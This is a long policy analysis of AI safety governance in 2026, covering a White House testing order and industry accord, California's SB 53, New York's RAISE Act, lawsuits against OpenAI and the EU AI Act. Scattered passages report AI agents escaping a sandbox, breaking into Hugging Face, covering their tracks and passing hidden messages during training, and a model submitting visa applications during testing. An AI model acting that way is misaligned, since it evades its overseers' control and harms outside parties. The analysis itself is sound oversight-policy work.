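Outsiders would have to take the measurements. In his September essay, Amodei says that giving evaluators the same access as employees is the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures they could monitor, including how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. But companies have good commercial reasons to keep such figures secret, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed. A pact could perhaps work with less disclosure, because rivals need to know only whether a company is within the limit, which an evaluator could confirm without publishing the company's results.

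Neither Pachocki's paragraph on common limits nor Anthropic's conditional offer to pause includes a penalty for a breach. The main consequence would be that the other companies resumed too. That threat may deter a company that expects to be caught quickly, but it does little to deter one that could train secretly for several months and gain a lead.

A pact would also have to cover every developer close enough to take advantage of it. Mowshowitz called on Google and other frontier developers to publish their scores as well. An agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would take many years, far longer than that lead. Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* He argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as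 much computing power for AI, and that this matters more as AI does more of the research. The United States might then lose little by slowing down. He considers several objections, including that export controls on chips could fail and that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not. His argument makes a temporary slowdown by American companies alone more reasonable, but it does not show that one could last for years.

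Competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing on limits even when they want to. Agreements between rivals draw scrutiny, and a joint promise to delay new products closely resembles the kind the law is meant to prevent. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The companies could try to avoid this problem by adopting the same limit separately, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, but a court might still ask whether they had an understanding.

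American companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The general guidelines are no longer in force, and Just Security notes that antitrust agencies often take months to give an opinion on a particular plan. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for public comments on new guidance. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, responded that collaboration between AI companies can increase competition, which is more plausible for shared safety research than for a joint pause.

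Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour for safety collaboration, or copy the existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Companies could abuse a broad exemption by delaying products for profit and claiming to do so for safety, so Congress would have good reason to protect only pacts whose limits are checked by an outsider. Joining a pact would still be voluntary, but the law would determine what kind of pact companies could make.

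## The White House testing scheme and accord of 2026

The Trump administration made two voluntary arrangements with American AI developers in 2026. In June it issued an executive order inviting them to let the government test some models before release. Ten days later, the government used export controls to take one developer's models off the market, which raised doubts about how voluntary the testing was. In September six companies signed an accord promising internal controls and outside audits.

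### The June testing scheme

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in May. He backed off hours before the signing because his adviser David Sacks and some technology executives objected, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also lobbied against it, as Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

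The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, is mostly about defending computer systems. It directs federal agencies to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. These partners get early access partly so that they can better protect critical infrastructure.

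The access period comes before the trusted partners get the model and lasts at most 30 days. The order sets no minimum and does not fix how long the partners have the model before the public does. Summaries of the order often oversimplify this as 30 days of access before release.

Hacking is the only ability that makes a model "covered". A model that could help design a biological weapon, or that tended to resist correction, would not qualify on those grounds. This is a large gap for anyone worried about existential risk. Hacking skill does matter to loss of control, though, because a system that escaped its developer would probably have to break into other computers.

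The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggests that a developer could still benefit from taking part by influencing the choice of trusted partners and building credibility with the security agencies. These benefits are modest, and a developer in a hurry might well forgo them.

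### Whether it became licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its argument rests mainly on a short series of public events:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
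- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for the testing scheme but did not publish it.

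The export controls were compulsory, but they applied to one company's models. OpenAI complied with a request, and no published rule required it to wait the 12 days for the go-ahead. The evidence that the government approved individual customers is even weaker. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Officials may also have helped choose them, since the order allows that, but OpenAI's statement doesn't show that they accepted or rejected anyone.

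The Center therefore goes too far when it describes the administration as "individually approving the release" of the latest models, since this was not yet a general practice. But it is right that OpenAI was under pressure even without a formal order, because OpenAI had just seen a rival lose public access to its best models. The controls did not exclude Anthropic permanently, and by November it was offering a later version of Fable to the public.

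The episode helps the case for binding rules in one respect, because it shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market when it wants to. It also shows why critics fear that power, since the threshold is classified, the framework is secret, and Congress voted on neither. The Center imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, though it would be hard to detect from outside the government. The administration was also already in court with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, so even a justified restriction could look like retaliation.

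The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to define that power and add mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

### The accord, clause by clause

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is two pages long, including a signature page, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to AI in general, not to systems that far exceed the best humans.

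Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The most notable American companies that did not sign are Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the White House commitments of 2023. xAI had not signed those commitments, so its signature is a gain. Two weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective" safety standards (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). No Chinese or European developer signed.

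webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises the text, which asks each company for four "layers" of controls and audits.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, during both training and deployment. They must also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. These requirements cover much more than the June order, and the hacking rule plainly responds to the summer's break-ins. Including training was sensible, because OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another during training.

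Under the second layer, companies must "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The team's authority matters more than its existence, since OpenAI already had staff who noticed the warning signs in May. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

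The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and ensures that the company addresses their findings.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord states that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense, but that the companies will carry them out regardless.

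None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a promise to stop, so the accord is a step backwards on this point. An auditor can also confirm that the controls operate as intended without confirming that they are good enough. A company could pass with controls that work as designed but miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

### What "morally binding" means

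Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes a description of it as "almost like a constitution". In practice, "morally binding" means that a company that breaks the accord has broken its word but faces no legal consequence. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which takes companies to court for deceiving consumers.

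The accord falls short on all three of Abbott and Snidal's elements of hard law. It creates no legal obligation, its terms are imprecise, and no outside body has authority to apply them. SALT II held without legal force, but the United States and the Soviet Union could each observe much of what the other was doing. The AI companies will have trouble observing one another because the accord sends evidence of compliance to each company's own board.

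Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that some of the promised measures also repeat what the companies were already doing or had committed to. That makes it harder to tell what the accord changed.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They agreed on the deadlines below, which come from a White House statement summarised in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

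| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
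| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check its compliance | Whether anyone else sees the review |

The news site Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The meeting does add deadlines, which the 2023 commitments never had, and the public can see whether the six named companies meet them. However, there is no penalty for missing one. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the new controls will monitor models' alignment around "critical areas", but a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), points out that nobody has yet fully defined those areas.

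The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies have to hire the auditor a month before they need any standards for it to check. The board committee may hold its first review at about the time those standards appear, when the auditor has had little to examine. Hiring the auditor early may have a practical purpose, since it can help a company see what its standards lack, but an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice.

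### Who audits the companies

The company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit unless someone else offers to. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no approved auditors. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls this a serious gap. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company would still keep its promise if its auditor agreed to examine only a narrow set of controls or had helped design them. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work.

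Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications would probably bring it business and keep some competitors out. Other firms see a market too. By early November, the accounting firm EY was advising company boards about the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). Desai's description of the gap is accurate, but her interest is a reason to be wary of her preferred remedy. Accreditation in particular could exclude people who understand how models misbehave but have no background in formal auditing. She concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

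A hypothetical example shows how much an auditor's strictness matters. Suppose 20% of companies have controls that do not work. A strict auditor passes 95% of companies with sound controls and 20% of those with broken controls. Of the companies it passes, (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5% have broken controls. If a lenient auditor passes the same share of sound companies but 80% of those with broken controls, the figure is 17%, only slightly below the 20% among all companies.

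A customer who can't tell the strict auditor from the lenient one has to give every pass the same, middling weight. The company that hired the strict auditor then gets no credit for doing so and runs a greater risk of an embarrassing result. With no common standard, competition between companies could gradually favour the lenient auditor.

An audit can still be useful when the company being audited pays for it, as public companies do for audits of their finances. But financial auditors apply common accounting rules, and investors read their opinions. AI auditors would check standards that each company writes for itself. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues more broadly in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

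The results go to the board committee, and the four layers don't require the company to show them to the government, its rivals or the public. Yet The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying the purpose was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended. People can hardly gain much confidence from a report they never see. Publishing everything would be unwise, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but a company could publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the overall finding without much danger.

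After a bad audit, the committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problem, but it does not have to delay a release or tell anyone. The firm in the earlier example was $900 million better off if it broke its promise to wait, and the accord would not have changed that. A conscientious board might still stop the release, and the written report gives it a better reason than a vague worry from staff would.

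Two indirect consequences could make the accord stronger than it looks. The first is litigation. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and a company that had ignored its own auditor's warning would probably be in a worse position in court. The second is that the government might punish companies that anger it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, which prompted the task force's first "action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then told companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The June export controls give companies some reason to take this warning seriously. But companies can't know in advance what would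 trigger a response, so the threat may do more to keep them on good terms with the White House than to make their models safer.

### The case for speed and self-policing

The administration's main argument is that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow down. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president also defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

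An accord is also much faster than a law. Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. If the companies meet their first deadlines, they will have teams and auditors in place about three months after signing. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

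This is a reasonable defence of having the accord now, but a weaker one of leaving it voluntary. Competition with China is a serious objection to a long pause or a slow approval process, but hardly one to defining what makes an auditor independent or fining a company that does not hire one, since neither would delay a model by much. Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, it has some room for checks that take a little time.

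Trump doubted outside inspection for a different reason. He said the models are very complex and that it is hard to have somebody "get into" them. That is true, and it could limit the external auditors the companies promised to hire as much as government inspectors.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. The accord does little about the race, because each company promises to supervise itself and none promises to hold back if the others do. Amodei, who had called for that kind of restraint two weeks earlier, signed the accord but said that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

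### The government's own testers

A public laboratory could solve part of the auditor problem, because the companies would neither choose it nor pay it. The United States has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The story relied on unnamed sources, and an informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has altered a test result.

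There is still reason for concern, given how the administration behaved over the summer. The White House wants American models released quickly, is in a legal fight with one of the leading developers, and gave another permission to launch. A tester who answers to it could feel pressure to pass a favoured company's model or to find fault with a rival's. Even an honest result might then convince nobody, and the public has little other evidence while the June benchmarks stay classified and the auditors report only to company boards.

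## California and New York: company safety plans made law

Two states have made AI companies' own safety plans legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, a developer still writes its own plan but is legally required to follow it.

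### How a company's plan becomes a duty

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations of training compute. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model might pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, which matters because the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

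SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding by requiring the company to comply with it. If a framework promises to test whether each new frontier model can help with biological weapons, a company that skips the test breaks the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it risked only embarrassment. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. The act also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

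SB 53 would probably have settled the argument over Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use. Calling the release a preview would not have exempted Google, although it might have argued that the preview was mainly for evaluation, which the definition excludes.

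The state does not decide how strict the framework must be. A California State Assembly committee analysis acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a company need only pick "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", follow it and be honest about it. In February, Johnston's group accused OpenAI of breaking even this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A year earlier, before the law took effect, the group could only have given the company a bad grade. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

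Requiring companies to follow their own plans also gives them a reason to write plans that are easy to follow. For example, xAI's statement that it "may" shut down a dangerous system is almost impossible to breach. A company can also loosen its plan without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalty is probably large enough to make a company publish an overdue document, since publishing costs very little, but it is far too small to stop a release that brings in hundreds of millions of dollars.

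### What companies have to report

The definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm that reaches fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Slow displacement of people by AI would not qualify, and neither would lawful activity by the federal government.

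Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. These incidents are of four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
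- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

An official from the emergency office told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The text is a little less clear, because it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. The state could perhaps have argued that the agents deceived OpenAI by covering their tracks, but it would also have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

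By the state's reading, the law did not require a report of the best-known example of loss of control, even though it names loss of control as a danger. OpenAI has since asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even when the act requires a report, the public may not see it, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

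Staff are another source of information. Developers may not silence or punish covered employees who take certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. To be protected, though, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Someone at OpenAI who noticed agents leaving each other messages in May might have struggled to show reasonable cause for either belief.

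### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it the following March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, the law firm Davis Polk notes, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the same cap on penalties.

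| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

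The most important difference between the two laws may be who enforces them. New York's Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, and the act lets it write and enforce detailed rules for AI developers. If the department hires people who understand frontier models, it could become something close to an AI regulator. California's emergency office receives reports, but the state's main sanction is still a lawsuit after a breach.

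### Frontier models below the threshold

Both laws may miss some of the models they were written for. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall below California's threshold for a "frontier model".

The act's wording on later training narrows this gap somewhat. A developer has to count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the act does not cover the model. If the developer then trains that model with another 2 × 10^25, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the act covers the new version. But if it instead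 returns to the pretrained model and runs better reinforcement learning using 2.5 × 10^25, the total is only 9.5 × 10^25 and the act does not apply. The act could therefore cover only one of two equally capable models because of how the developer built them.

The act may cover more of the Claude models than Kaplan's statement suggests if his totals leave out later training that the act counts. The definition also does not mention the computing power that another model uses to write training material, so it is unclear whether a developer has to include it.

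Anthropic is probably still covered as a company, because Kaplan wrote "most", not "all", and training a single model above the line makes a company a frontier developer. But the main duties apply only to individual frontier models. The company must cover them in its framework, produce a release report for each new one, and report incidents involving them. The act only encourages incident reports for highly capable models below the line. Anthropic may still publish a safety report on such a model, but it would be doing so voluntarily. A rival that keeps all its models below the line is not a frontier developer.

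The problem will probably get worse as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 in two years. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would no longer cover such a model, even though the model would be no safer.

California's legislators wrote in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need further legislation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, he warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to KQED. The law he signed a year later still relies on a compute threshold, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that New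 York adopted California's definition of the models covered.

Training compute is a useful measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the number is much harder to dispute than the result of a capability test. Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models, but also many weaker ones. A better fix might be to keep the revenue test and apply the duties to a large developer's most capable models, whatever their training compute. California's technology department can advise legislators on changing the scope, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

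### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older and much more general laws. One lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which is roughly a condition that harms or endangers the community. The other is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices.

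The state alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. That allegation seems to fall under SB 53, but the complaint's caption does not cite that law. The state could still invoke SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to rely on violations of other statutes.

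Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay civil penalties. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would go further than SB 53, which leaves the design of those tests to the company. But the court would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, and there is no settled standard. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

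According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also says that it has been transparent and that most of the cases it has found were of low severity. OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since an order against one company leaves its rivals free to carry on. But this is a weak defence against the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI itself said and did. As of 17 November, neither the BBC nor the Guardian had reported a ruling or a response from OpenAI in court, so California's claims remain allegations.

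The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without details of each case, which the state accuses OpenAI of withholding, even under subpoena.

### The suit to halt development

Four days before the state sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the same court for a much more drastic order. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying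 more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable systems on their own.

Much of the complaint's argument relies on statements by AI company leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Musk's remark about "civilization destruction". The complaint also lists recent incidents, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs call the pursuit of superintelligence itself an unlawful practice. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

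The nonprofits face a harder task than the state. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the main harm lies in the future. A chief executive's frightening forecast is evidence of danger, but it does not by itself make the company's work illegal. The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose to regulate it rather than ban it. A judge may well decide that a freeze on an entire industry is a matter for legislators. Even without a freeze, the suit could force the companies to hand over internal documents if it gets far enough.

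### What courts can do about an existential danger

The threat of damages is weakest against the worst outcomes, for the reasons Shavell gave: the damages could exceed a company's assets, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue. A court judgment against an AI developer would also be worthless if its systems permanently disempowered humanity. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

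Liability for smaller accidents can still reduce the larger danger when the same precaution helps prevent both. Suppose poor monitoring gives a company a 5% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $500 million in damages, an expected cost of $25 million a year. Better monitoring that halves the chance would save the company $12.5 million a year in expected damages, so it would buy that monitoring for $10 million a year, and the public would also get some protection against a worse failure. But if a precaution reduces only the chance of extinction, the threat of damages gives the company no reason to pay for it.

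An injunction can come before the harm, so it suits an irreversible danger much better, but persuading a judge to grant one is difficult. Courts are used to judging whether a factory is likely to poison a river, and they can hear from engineers who have studied similar factories. Experts on extinction from AI would give them estimates ranging from almost zero to almost certain. A narrow order, such as one forbidding a company to test hacking agents without a secure barrier between them and the internet, has a better chance. It would rest on failures that have already happened, and a court could check whether the company obeyed it.

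Even a broad injunction would bind only the companies in the case. Developers in China could continue, and so could American companies that the plaintiffs had not sued.

### The objection to a patchwork

The Trump administration objects that laws like SB 53 could leave a company with fifty sets of rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it with federal law.

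With a single standard, companies would spend less on lawyers, and a state with little expertise could not impose a badly designed rule on a product that people use everywhere. SB 53's drafters evidently accepted this argument within California, because the law stops the state's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

The objection is weak against these two laws, though. They cover the same models, and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one in each case. The companies with the heaviest duties can easily afford to do this. The objection would be much stronger if states began to demand conflicting tests or if each demanded to approve models before release.

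Pre-emption would be an improvement if Congress replaced the state laws with a national duty at least as strict and gave someone the means to enforce it. If Congress only removed the state laws, companies could again abandon their published safety plans without breaking any law written for frontier AI, and the main federal check on the companies would be an accord they can break without penalty.

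## The European Union's AI Act: binding duties with a voluntary code

The European Union's AI Act applies directly to companies, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, which binds only the governments that join it. The Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces those duties and can seek fines or have a model taken off the European market. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

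### Models with "systemic risk"

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, defines this as a risk that comes from high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and affects the European market through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no minimum number of deaths, whereas California's starts at fifty. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the dangers developers must address, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks.

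According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The hypothetical model that fell outside California's law was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the European threshold. Most of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan described as below 10^26 probably exceed the European threshold too.

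The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, notes that the Commission can update the criteria as technology develops, and that a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting them. This flexibility handles efficient training better than a fixed threshold that only a legislature can change. But the Commission must still notice a capable model whose developer had no duty to announce it.

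Article 55 sets four main duties for developers of these models. They must test the models, including by attacking them to find flaws, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and secure the models and the hardware they run on. California mostly holds a company to the plan it wrote, but under the European law a company could follow its own plan fully and still be in breach because the plan does too little.

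### What the code adds

These duties are general enough to leave a lot of room for argument, which the code is supposed to reduce. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others, according to a Commission text reproduced by Portugal Global. The law firm Paul Weiss says three drafts preceded the final version, which was expected in May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

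The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories did. It decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, evaluates its models against that level, and goes ahead only if they meet it. It also sends the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time of release, and normally has independent outsiders evaluate the model.

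The company still chooses the acceptable level of risk, which was the main weakness of the Seoul frameworks, but it must now justify that choice to an authority that can demand more.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Mistral has signed the code but had still not published its Seoul framework in July 2026. It may have given the AI Office a framework privately, since the code does not always require publication.

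Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. *Article 55* requires a developer outside the code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether those means are good enough. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Signing mainly makes compliance easier. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites guidelines in which the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other companies to expect more requests for information.

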